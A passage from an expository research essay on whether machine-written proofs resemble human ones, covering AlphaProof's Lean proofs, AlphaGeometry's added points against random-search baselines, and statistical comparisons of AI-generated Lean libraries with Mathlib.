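Too many `have` statements can also make a proof harder to read. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert who reviewed a machine-written Lean project complained of "long walls" of `have` statements. Not every line of the 2025 proofs was readable. Asher quoted one that repeated nearly the same long expression six times.

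The improvement in readability fits Morrison's view that the strange style came from self-play, if the newer provers relied more on language models trained on ordinary mathematical writing. But the problems, output formats and search methods also changed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A proof can also have readable intermediate statements and an unusual central idea, as Aristotle's use of derangements in P1 shows.

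### A better way to read the proofs

A more careful study would need many proofs and readers who don't know who or what wrote them. To judge the central idea, it should use problems that, unlike P2, have several quite different solutions.

Some of the strangeness of AlphaProof's proofs comes from Lean itself. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), whose theorems AxiomProver proved in Lean, warns that Lean proofs spell out bookkeeping that mathematicians leave out, and tend to follow whichever lemmas are most convenient. A fair study would therefore compare AlphaProof's proofs with human proofs written in Lean rather than in English.

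Lean proofs by Myers can serve as controls for all three problems. He wrote those for P1 and P6 before the olympiad, so he can't have copied AlphaProof's. He wrote the one for P2 during the event. *Imo2024P2* gives that problem's Lean statement and links to his complete solution.

But these proofs are more polished than AlphaProof's, because Mathlib's reviewers had shortened them and Myers had moved some generally useful lemmas into the library. A prover has to include any lemmas the library lacks in its own solution. Researchers should use the versions from before review and put the lemmas Myers moved back into the file.

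Researchers should clean up every proof in the same way by removing comments, standardizing variable names and spacing, and pruning unnecessary tactics, then have Lean check the result again. They shouldn't replace one mathematical argument with another. David Renshaw, who builds tools for animating Lean proofs, published a heavily cleaned-up version of AlphaProof's P2 proof. It helps readers understand the proof, but such extensive editing could make the proof look more human.

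Removing comments matters because readers may rely on them more than on the code. *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system that checks students' proofs, reports that the system's Lean code gave 20 of 23 students no additional information they needed. The other three found the comments useful, and one learned from a comment that Lean had accepted a step only because both sides reduced to zero. The students had only a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax, so readers in this study would need to know both Lean and olympiad mathematics.

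Each reader should see only the human or the machine proof of a problem, and should read the cleaned-up version first, without being told its source. After scoring that version, the reader should guess whether a human or a machine wrote the proof. With 24 proofs, a reader guessing at random would get 17 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time. Readers who do this well are probably recognizing the source, so their scores may reflect what they expect of machines. Readers who have already seen AlphaProof's 2024 proofs should read proofs of other problems.

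**Agree on the scoring sheet first.** The IMO already does something similar. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that organizers set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, covering how many points the typical kinds of progress are worth. Here the scheme would need a list of known human solutions, such as those in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024). A simple sheet could look like this:

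| What the reader scores | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Most lines look like ordinary Lean | Ordinary and odd lines are mixed | Most lines look odd |
| Order of steps | Follows a listed solution | Has the same steps in another order | Has no clear match |
| Central idea | Matches a listed solution | Matches one in part | Matches none |

Readers would first score the order and central idea from the cleaned-up proof, then see the original and score its surface. AlphaProof's proof of P2 would probably get 0 for surface, 1 for order and 2 for its central idea. A single overall score would hide these differences.

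The scores should also stay separate from judgements of quality. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) uses a five-part scoring sheet for machine-written Lean proofs that covers structure, the wording of lemma statements, tactics, reuse and human readability. Those criteria suit work on improving proofs, but a clear, well-organized proof can use an idea that no person has tried. Statistical measures of style could supplement the readers' scores.

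**Measure agreement between readers.** At least two people should score each proof independently. Suppose two readers judge whether 40 proofs use a human central idea. Each answers yes for 30 proofs, and they agree on 34. That is 85 per cent agreement, but two people who each said yes at random three-quarters of the time would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

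$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.60$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.60, the readers agree reasonably well but still disagree on six of the 40 proofs. Researchers should report the scores readers gave before any discussion, because one confident expert can persuade the others. If agreement is much lower, researchers should make the scoring sheet more precise and test it on new proofs before comparing AlphaProof with people.

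## AlphaGeometry's added points and human geometry practice

AlphaProof's training included human proofs, so it could have copied any human habits that appear in its work. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for plane geometry, learned from no human proofs. If it adds the same extra points to a diagram that people add, the resemblance can't come from copying human solutions.

### Why a proof may need an extra point

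Many geometry proofs use a point that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose AB = AC in a triangle ABC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Let D be the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal, including those at B and C. Geometers call a point like D an auxiliary construction. Finding one is difficult for a program because there is no limit to the points it could add.

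*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple problem of this kind to show how AlphaGeometry works. A symbolic engine derives every fact it can from the problem statement. It applies fixed geometric rules, and it writes relations between angles, distances and ratios as linear equations and solves them (taking logarithms makes AB/CD = EF/GH linear). If the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, a language model proposes one construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC", and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. AlphaGeometry repeats this for up to 16 rounds, keeping the 512 most promising sets of constructions after each round.

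### Training examples without human proofs

The language model learned from theorems that a program generated at random. Suppose the program draws a triangle ABC, a perpendicular from B that meets AC at D, and a perpendicular from C that meets AB at E. The two perpendiculars meet at H. The engine then derives everything it can about the diagram, including that AH is perpendicular to BC.

To turn this fact into a training example, the program traces the proof back through each deduction to the premises it used and discards the rest of the diagram. It then checks which points the statement needs. "AH is perpendicular to BC" needs only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses circles through D and E, so the program moves D and E out of the problem and into the proof. A model trained on the result is given a problem about four points and learns to add the other two.

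The program also tries removing every subset of the added points, in case the proof works without them. It produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs from nearly a billion random starting diagrams, and 9 million of those theorems needed added points. The model trained on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million.

None of the 30 IMO problems in the test set appeared among the generated theorems, but nearly 20 problems from an older collection of 231 did. Random generation can therefore rediscover geometry that people already know.

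### What people still supplied

People chose the list of constructions AlphaGeometry uses. It includes midpoints, centroids and excentres, each available in one step, and Trinh and colleagues think this is why the program rediscovered known theorems. If AlphaGeometry adds a centroid where a person would, the reason may be that the centroid is a single named construction in both its list and human geometry. Researchers could test this by training the model on data generated from a shorter list, with only lines, circles and their intersections, and checking whether it still builds centroids.

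People also wrote the engine's rules, which determine what a new point is good for. Training fitted the model to this particular engine. A version trained only on the 9 million theorems with added points solved 21 of the 30 IMO problems instead of 25, apparently because its training data included less of what the engine can deduce by itself. *Newclid* (2024) points out that AlphaGeometry can't apply the Pythagorean theorem, which every IMO contestant knows. An odd-looking point may therefore make up for a theorem the engine lacks.

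The test problems were also written by humans. Only 75 per cent of recent IMO geometry problems can be expressed in AlphaGeometry's language, even after excluding combinatorial ones. Human-made theorems also tend to be symmetrical, unlike most of the generated ones.

AlphaGeometry2, the successor, provides less clear evidence. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the system's language model was trained from scratch on synthetic data. But *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a full system that combines several models, some of which started from versions of Gemini trained on human mathematics, so a human-looking point from the full system could come from that text.

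### Comparisons with human solutions

Trinh and colleagues sent AlphaGeometry's solutions from the 2000 and 2015 olympiads to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. As with AlphaProof, full marks don't show that the proofs are human-like. Trinh and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry works with much lower-level tools than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read.

Among the 25 problems AlphaGeometry solved, the three with the lowest average contestant scores had the longest proofs. If proof length and human difficulty were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,300. But among problems with an average score above 3.5 out of 7, the correlation between proof length and score was −0.06. Mathematical hardness is enough to explain the pattern.

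The best-known comparison comes from Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaGeometry2 solved in 19 seconds. Triangle ABC has incentre I (the point where the angle bisectors meet), and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that angle KIL and another angle in the diagram add up to 180°. Chervonyi and colleagues say that contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on line BI such that angle AEB is 90°.

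The right angle makes L the centre of the circle through A, B and E, so L is equally far from A and E. This connects the midpoint L to the angle bisector BI, and several pairs of similar triangles follow. E also lies on the line KL, because E, K and L are each halfway between A and a point on BC. For E, that point is the reflection of A in BI.

Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts and IMO medallists saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. They discuss three more:

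| Problem | Points AlphaGeometry2 added | Usual human approach, according to Chervonyi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 IMO, Problem 3 | The midpoint of one arc of the circumcircle | Not described, but they call the point unconventional because it breaks the symmetry |
| 2014 IMO, Problem 3 | Four reflections of given points | Ratios, trigonometry or inversion |
| 2009 IMO shortlist, G7 | 13 points, mostly centres of circles | Complex numbers, trigonometry or an inequality |

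The developers picked these examples, and their own experts judged them. The examples also mix differences in available methods with differences in the choice of points. AlphaGeometry2 had no trigonometry, complex numbers or inversion, so it had to add points where a person could calculate. Its solutions would therefore differ from the usual ones even if its language model chose points exactly as a person would. The choice of points is more informative, and some of the points are familiar. The statement of Problem 4 itself includes the midpoint of an arc.

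### Solving problems without insight

Other methods solve many of the same problems without learning where to add points. Wu's method, from the 1970s, doesn't have to add any. It gives each point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows. For the triangle with AB = AC, let B be (0, 0), C be (1, 0) and A be (x, y). Equal sides give x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², so x = ½. The tangents of the angles at B and C, y/x and y/(1 − x), are therefore equal, and the proof doesn't use the midpoint of BC.

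Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 IMO problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the method was considerably stronger than that, and that it and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

The more direct baseline keeps a symbolic engine and replaces the language model with randomly added points. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They solved 25 problems by adding random points and rerunning their engine up to 4,096 times per problem. They also found a false step in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, which reduces its total to 24.

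| Method | Source of added points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as rerun by Sinha and colleagues | None | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| The same engine with GPT-4 | A general language model | 15 |
| The same engine with fixed rules | Templates written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | A model trained on synthetic theorems | 24 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine alone | None | 15 |
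| The same engine with random points | Chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | Chance, guided by the diagram | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several trained models | 30 |

The random solver didn't win by making more attempts. AlphaGeometry's published settings allow up to 512 × 32 × 16, or about 262,000, engine runs per problem, though the random solver could add up to six points before each run. The random solver's engine may have helped, because it is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, an important technique in hard problems. Running random points through AlphaGeometry's engine would show how much the language model contributes.

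Calling the added points "random" is also slightly misleading. The solver picks a construction, such as a midpoint or a reflection, from a list that people wrote and applies it to randomly chosen objects. Much of the useful human knowledge may already be in the list.

AlphaGeometry2 also depends heavily on chance. Using only the most likely output, with no search, its models solved two of the 26 IMO problems that need added points. With 32 varied samples, they solved nine.

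HAGeo, Duan and colleagues' main system, chooses points slightly more carefully. It calculates coordinates for the diagram, looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that falls on an existing circle, and picks among the candidates at random. One of its rules selects the foot of a perpendicular when that foot lies on another line. The example given is the foot of the perpendicular from B to the bisector of angle A, which lies on the line through the midpoints of AB and BC. Relabelling the triangle turns this into the point E from the 2024 problem, so a rule that can be stated in one sentence covers a point that looked creative to experts. HAGeo solved that problem in under 20 seconds, although Duan and colleagues don't say which points it used.

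### A random solver that fails where people struggle

Duan and colleagues also tested the methods on 409 olympiad problems, each with a difficulty rating from 1 to 7 that users of a Chinese mathematics app had given it. The percentages solved were:

| Human rating | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 77.7 |
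| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 40.8 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

With the five difficulty levels numbered 1 to 5, the correlation between failure and human difficulty is 0.52 for AlphaGeometry, 0.57 for the solver that adds random points, and 0.59 for HAGeo. The random solver has no trained network, and so no learned information about people, but its failures follow human ratings at least as closely as AlphaGeometry's do. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a prover can fail where people struggle without modelling them. Any study that finds a similar correlation for a trained geometry prover should run a random solver on the same problems before attributing the correlation to training.

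The totals are less fair to AlphaGeometry because Duan and colleagues cut its beam from 512 to 16, so that it could finish in 90 minutes on their machine, and ran it on its own slower engine. The choice of points does matter on harder problems. With 8,192 attempts, adding random points solved 25 per cent of problems rated 4 to 5, while HAGeo solved 51 per cent.

### A geometry agent that started from human text

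Unlike AlphaGeometry, InternGeometry began as a general language model. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 7,000 examples, made by translating existing problems and adding solutions. The agent then practised on about 6,000 synthetic problems, which got harder when its average reward exceeded one half and easier when it didn't. After this practice, it solved 44 of 50 IMO problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry2. It had solved 22 before the synthetic practice, and a version that practised on the same problems in no particular order solved 38.

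Zhao and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of steps in the engine's proof because, they say, Trinh and colleagues found a positive correlation between proof length and human difficulty. This claim overstates the result, which came from the three hardest problems. The curriculum follows proof length and the agent's success, so it doesn't teach the agent what people find difficult.

On Problem 6 of the 2018 IMO, InternGeometry added a point T on a diagonal of the given quadrilateral, a second point where two circles meet, and the reflections of T in all four sides. InternGeometry started from human text, but its developers, Zhao and colleagues, say this construction differs fundamentally from human solutions, most of which used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2, by contrast, found a point that fits a simple hand-written rule. Two selected examples can't establish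 a trend, so researchers need to measure resemblance to human work on every problem.

### An overlap score

A simple score could measure how many of a machine's added points also appear in human solutions. Let $M$ be the set of points the machine added, after pruning any it didn't need, and let $H_1, H_2, \dots$ be the sets added in the known human solutions. The raw overlap is

$$O = \max_j \frac{|M \cap H_j|}{|M \cup H_j|}$$

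which is the number of shared points divided by the number of different points in the two solutions together, using the human solution that matches best. If a machine and a person each add two points and share one, the overlap is 1/3.

Researchers should match points by position. E can be described as both "the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI" and "the intersection of BI and KL", so comparing the wording would miss the match. A program can draw several random diagrams that satisfy the problem's conditions and count two points as the same if they coincide in all of them.

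The score needs a chance level, $C$, which gives a corrected score in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

$$S = \frac{O - C}{1 - C}$$

Calculating $C$ by drawing random points from everything the machine could have built gives a chance level that is far too low. With 200 possible points and two on each side, the average overlap would be about 0.007, so an observed overlap of 1/3 would give a corrected score of 0.33. Most random points are useless, whereas every successful proof contains useful ones. If only a handful of points help with a problem, any two solvers will often pick the same one.

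A better chance level comes from random points that lead to a proof. Researchers would run random points through the machine's own engine until they had, say, 100 proofs of each problem, prune them in the same way, and average their overlap with the same human solutions. If that average were 0.25, the corrected score in the example would fall to 0.11. A problem where $C$ is 1 has only one workable set of points, so researchers should exclude it.

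HAGeo can provide a second, stricter baseline. If AlphaGeometry's overlap exceeds that of random points but not HAGeo's, the resemblance probably comes from a shared preference for points that lie on existing lines and circles. Any solver can benefit from that preference without information about people.

If every human solution to a problem uses coordinates or trigonometry, there are no human points to match, and a score of zero would reflect only the difference in tools. Researchers could ask olympiad contestants to solve these problems using only the engine's methods. Long constructions also score low, even when they include every point in a short human solution. If AlphaGeometry2's 13 points for the 2009 problem included both points of a two-point human solution, the overlap would be only 2/13, or 0.15. Researchers could also report the share of human points that the machine found, which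 would be 100% in this example.

The random solver also has to solve a problem before it can provide a chance level. With 8,192 attempts, it solved 218 of the 409 problems, mostly the easier ones, which is still more than enough for the comparison. If the difference between a machine's overlap and chance has a standard deviation of 0.3 across problems, 50 problems give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.12.

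AlphaGeometry2's models would suit a first test. Chervonyi and colleagues trained one model with 3.3 billion parameters from scratch on synthetic geometry, and gave the same geometry training to a Gemini model of that size already trained on human mathematics. The two performed about equally well on the 50 IMO problems, so differences in strength would barely affect the comparison, but they proposed slightly different points. If the Gemini model scored higher on resemblance to human practice across repeated training runs, human text would be the likely source of the difference. If both scored equally far above chance, the construction list and the engine's rules would be more likely sources of the resemblance.

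## Measuring how natural and readable machine-written Lean proofs are

Expert readers can judge only a handful of proofs, while AI systems now write Lean libraries of millions of lines. Two studies from late 2026 measured such libraries by computer, and both found clear differences from human work. The differences are hard to interpret, partly because "natural" can mean similar to the proofs people write, easy to read, or useful as library code.

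For example, these can diverge in a proof that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1. The proof below adapts an example from Aryal (2026), *Studying proof data with proof theory*.

```lean
theorem small_gap (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The `have` line proves that x ≤ z, and the last line uses this fact. A shorter proof puts the first step inside the second, as `exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)`. A third proof is the single word `omega`, which calls an automatic solver for whole-number arithmetic.

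People write all three kinds of proof. A beginner would probably find the first easiest to follow, while someone maintaining a library might prefer `omega`, which doesn't depend on the names of lemmas. Even length is ambiguous. The `omega` proof has the shortest text but probably the longest formal object for the kernel to check, because the solver adds a certificate, which justifies its answer in detail.

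### Length and intermediate claims

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared Mathlib with six other libraries. People review every contribution to two of them, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics). The other four are AI-generated, with little or no line-by-line human review. One of these, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

Their main measure of proof structure is the number of inline claims, which are `have` and `suffices` steps inside a theorem's proof. Other proofs can't use a fact stated this way, so a high count suggests that the author left useful lemmas inside long proofs.

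| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text in declarations used once (%) | Instances (%) | Private (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31 | 10.7 | 1.1 |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37 | 2.7 | 17.2 |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51 | 0.8 | 18.7 |
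| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61 | 1.2 | 37.1 |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | People | 0.89 | Not given | 6.4 | 3.3 |

All four AI-generated libraries have more inline claims than the three human-written ones. Their median proofs are also longer, at 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17. Length doesn't fully explain the extra claims, because the AI-generated libraries state 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written ones.

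If authorship made no difference, the four AI-generated libraries would rank above the other three by chance one time in 35. Asher and Pellegrino also chose to report the measures that best illustrated the differences, out of several dozen candidates. The pattern is therefore good evidence about these seven libraries but weaker evidence about AI-written Lean in general.

The last row of the table is a control, made up of one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library in collections called Archive and Counterexamples. People write and review these proofs, but the proofs have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Someone who wants to prove one theorem has less reason to turn each step into a reusable lemma. A high count of inline claims is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote a proof, especially an olympiad solution.

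Asher and Pellegrino argue against one version of this explanation. A library built to prove particular theorems contains many results that nothing else uses, so if this purpose caused the extra claims, those results should have more of them. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use have 3.47 claims on average, and unused ones have 2.17. But an author focused on one target might also write the lemmas leading to it without much thought for reuse, so purpose could still explain the extra claims.

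Gaps in the library can also lengthen a proof. *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof of about 3,500 lines that AxiomProver wrote for a new theorem in number theory. More than 1,000 of those lines derive a consequence of a classical theorem that the paper simply cites. Chen and colleagues say the Lean proof doesn't at first glance resemble their own account, which they wrote afterwards for human readers.

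### Reuse and design choices

Reuse separates the two groups less clearly. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, more than half of the text is in declarations used exactly once within the library. But FormalFrontier is close to CSLib on this measure, and PhysLib is slightly worse than Tau Ceti. Many of the single-use declarations in Atlas and CSLib Frontier form chains in which each lemma is used only to prove the next. An AI system could therefore reduce its inline claims by moving each one into its own lemma, without making the library any more useful.

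The last two columns of the table measure design choices. An instance tells Lean that an object has a certain structure, for example that the integers form a ring, so that general results about rings apply to them automatically. A private declaration is one that other files can't use. The AI-generated libraries have fewer instances and many more private declarations. On both measures, Mathlib's one-off proofs are like the rest of Mathlib, so the purpose of the code doesn't explain the difference.

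These choices matter for library quality, but they are weak evidence of how a prover reasons. A system that solves one contest problem at a time rarely has to decide whether other files should be able to use its results.

### The mix of proof steps

Aryal compared the steps themselves, using a random sample of 96 projects, with about 36,000 theorems, from OpenAI's public collection of AI-written mathematics. Aryal also included two human research projects because Mathlib is unusually polished.

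Lean turns the tactics in a proof into a tree of logical steps. Aryal reduces each step to what he calls a gesture, which keeps the kind of inference but not what the inference is about. For example, deducing a = c from a = b and b = c is the same gesture whatever a, b and c are. This makes proofs of different theorems comparable.

Each project then gets a profile showing how often it uses the 300 most common gestures. Aryal measures how far OpenAI's profiles are from Mathlib's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Any sample of projects differs somewhat from the rest, so he also measures how far random sets of 96 Mathlib projects are from the rest of Mathlib. OpenAI's projects are 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as these random samples.

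Part of this distance comes from automatic solvers. Their certificates account for 32 per cent of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9 per cent of those in Mathlib's. When Aryal collapses each certificate into a single step, the ratio falls to 3.7. Collapsing the output of rewriting tactics in the same way gives 3.4, and removing both kinds of output gives 3.9. The human research projects fall from 1.8 to 1.1 once automation is collapsed, so most of their distance from Mathlib came from their use of tools.

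The remaining distance could still reflect subject matter, because the comparison of steps doesn't match projects by subject. With solver and rewriting output removed, the most distinctive pattern in OpenAI's proofs is a chain of lemmas about inequalities, which some areas of mathematics need more than others.

The measure is also sensitive to changes in which tactics Mathlib's contributors prefer. They recently switched from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, that does the same job. Aryal counts the two as one gesture. Counting them separately would increase OpenAI's distance from Mathlib by 13 per cent.

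### How much repetition a proof avoids

A proof is compressible if it uses the same argument more than once, because the author can prove that argument once as a named lemma and then cite it. Suppose a proof has 60 steps when written out in full. A ten-step argument appears three times, a six-step argument appears twice, and the other 18 steps don't repeat.

Proving the ten-step argument once takes ten steps, naming it takes one, and using it three times takes three, for a total of 14 steps instead of 30. Naming the six-step argument reduces its total from 12 steps to nine. With both arguments named, the proof has 41 steps.

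Aryal measures compression in bits, where one bit means halving the length. The available compression here is log₂(60/41), or 0.55 bits. An author who names only the six-step argument gets the proof down to 57 steps, which is 0.07 bits, or 13 per cent of what was available. An author who names only the ten-step argument realizes 81 per cent. For a whole collection of proofs, the share is

$$\text{realized share} = \frac{\sum \log_2(S/A)}{\sum \log_2(S/G)}$$

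where $S$ is a proof's size with everything written out, $A$ is its size using only those of the author's named claims that save space, and $G$ is its size after a program names every repeated argument worth naming.

| Source | Realized share, all proofs (%) | Realized share, proofs without automation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73 | 86 |
| Human research projects | 61 | 82 |
| OpenAI | 31 | 55 |
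| Sphere packing, by Math Inc's Gauss | 14 | 33 |

The claims in OpenAI's proofs save slightly more than those in Mathlib's, at 0.035 bits per proof compared with 0.029. Their share of the total saving is lower, at 31 per cent compared with 73, because OpenAI's proofs contain about three times as much compressible repetition. Much of that repetition is inside solver certificates, where an author can't name anything. The second column is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still shows a substantial gap.

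The available compression is also small. It averages 0.115 bits for OpenAI's proofs, which would make a typical proof about 8 per cent shorter. The program counts only exact repetition, so it misses the usual kind of mathematical lemma, which covers several different cases at once.

A related measure is whether a proof is longer with its author's intermediate claims than without them. In the theorem about x, y and z, the claim `hxz` is used only once, so naming it lengthens the proof. The intermediate claims lengthen 40 per cent of proofs in OpenAI's sample, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib and 26 per cent in the human research projects. Most of the excess consists of claims used only once, and it remains when Aryal excludes proofs that call automation. These claims are wasteful only in terms of compression, since a claim used once can still help a reader.

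Different measures can also give opposite impressions of the same work. Of the AI-written collections Aryal studied, the sphere-packing proofs have the mix of steps closest to that of human code but achieve the smallest share of the available compression.

Aryal tested the software behind these figures against results that logic guarantees. One test at first failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two programming errors. After fixes for these and a few smaller problems, every proof passed the test.

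### Predictability under a model of human proofs

Another approach is to train a language model on human proofs and measure how well it predicts new ones. Aryal trained a very simple model on Mathlib's source code. It predicts each token from the previous four, and a token to which it gives probability $p$ gets a score of $-\log_2 p$ bits. Mathlib text that the model hadn't seen averaged 5.15 bits per token, and OpenAI's text averaged 7.00. An average OpenAI token was therefore about 3.6 times less likely under the model than an average Mathlib token.

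Names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions account for 76 per cent of this gap. The human research projects score 6.67 bits, so the gap between Mathlib and other human work is about four-fifths as large as the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI's proofs. The parts of those projects that people wrote for later inclusion in Mathlib score 5.15 bits, the same as Mathlib. The model's score mostly measures how closely a text follows Mathlib's conventions.

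Asher and Pellegrino tried a similar measure but left it out of their main results. It found three of the four AI-generated libraries more predictable from Mathlib than either of two human-written libraries, CSLib and PhysLib. Read naively, this would mean that those three are more natural than the two human-written libraries.

Padding can also make a proof more predictable. When Aryal trained a model on proof steps instead of text, OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's both averaged 3.27 bits per step. After he excluded proofs with wasteful claims, OpenAI's averaged 3.37 and Mathlib's 3.13. The unnecessary claims had made OpenAI's proofs look more typical because they were such ordinary steps.

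### Language-model judges and human readers

ProofJudge, which Asher and Pellegrino cite, uses a language model to score the quality of Lean proofs, and other tools use one to find duplicated material or unnecessary hypotheses. A model's judgments can reflect things that simple counts miss, but they may also favour writing like the model's own, so researchers should check its scores against human ones.

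A language model's comprehension is a poor substitute for a person's. *SaltBench* (2026) describes a test in which a model read Lean code it hadn't written, produced under two conditions. The model correctly answered every scored question about whether an output met the code's specification. On questions about which definitions the code used, it scored 97.3 and 97.7 per cent for the two conditions. Scores this high can't show which code is easier to read, and a person may still struggle with code that a model reads easily.

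Tests with human raters are rarer. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) reports a study in which 14 researchers and students familiar with Lean read proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, each beside two anonymous Lean versions, and rated how faithfully each version followed the steps of the textbook proof. Versions from the study's own method averaged 4.52, and those from an earlier collection averaged 3.68. This is a good way to measure resemblance to a particular human proof, but a faithful version can still be hard to read.

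Researchers could test readability directly by asking people which hypotheses a proof relies on at a given step and timing their answers. They could check the answers by removing a hypothesis and rerunning the proof in Lean.

Translating a formal proof into natural language can also make it readable without changing the proof itself. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) turn each tactic into a sentence, then combine the sentences into an ordinary proof. More than 80 per cent of the individual sentences were correct when templates guided the language model, compared with about half without templates. If readers find such a translation natural, that may be because of the translator rather than the prover.

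Some readers only want to know what a proof establishes and don't need to follow it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The Lean proofs were 379 times as large as the statements a person would have to check. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an expert would have to compare each with its standard meaning. The proof statistics above don't measure this work.

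### What proof-shortening tools remove

Several tools rewrite a finished proof and have Lean check that the new version still works. Aryal describes ImProver, which rewrites proofs to improve a chosen measure such as length, and LeanPolish, a collection of tens of thousands of small verified edits. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a language model to simplify proofs. According to Aryal, it more than halves their length on competition benchmarks. Provers trained on the simplified proofs also do better, and the proofs run faster.

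If a tool can delete half of a proof, that half wasn't necessary. Much of what looks alien in a machine-written proof may be left over from the search, like the steps that NanoProof's pruning removes.

The shortest proof isn't always the most human. Aryal notes that the first language-model prover for Lean found shorter proofs than Mathlib's in more than a third of cases. A tool that minimizes length may also replace several readable steps with one call to a solver.

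Aryal's data suggest that removing redundant claims would largely eliminate one conspicuous habit in OpenAI's proofs but leave most of their difference from Mathlib. The most distinctive pattern in these proofs was a call to `omega` within a chain of equations, often to prove a claim used only once. Proofs with wasteful claims accounted for 76 per cent of the excess on this pattern. But when Aryal kept only proofs without such waste, OpenAI's overall mix of steps was still 4.6 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples were.

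A direct test would run the same shortening tool on human and machine proofs of the same theorems, then measure the gap again.

### Subject, age and review

Subject matter affects these measures a great deal, but it can't explain all the differences between Mathlib and the AI-generated libraries. Mathlib's 26 main areas range from 0.03 to 0.52 inline claims per theorem, all below FormalFrontier's 0.81. None of these areas has more than 6.9 per cent private declarations, while every AI-generated library has at least 14 per cent. The evidence from instance declarations is weaker, because some Mathlib areas have as few as 2.2 per cent, which puts FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti within the range of human-written mathematics.

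The libraries' age is harder to rule out. Mathlib's contributors have spent years splitting long proofs, generalizing lemmas and removing duplicates, while the AI-generated libraries are new. Comparing them with Mathlib's current files therefore mixes the effects of who wrote the proofs and how much they were later maintained. Early versions of Mathlib files would be a better match.

Asher and Pellegrino count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. The differences between their groups may therefore come from human review as much as from human authorship. To separate the two effects, researchers could put AI-written proofs through Mathlib's normal review and measure them before and after.

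Software versions can bias the sample too. Aryal had to compile every collection against the same version of Mathlib, and 67 per cent of the theorems in Aristotle's IMO solutions no longer worked. Longer proofs were more likely to break, so the remaining proofs make the collection look more concise than it was.

### What style shows about human information

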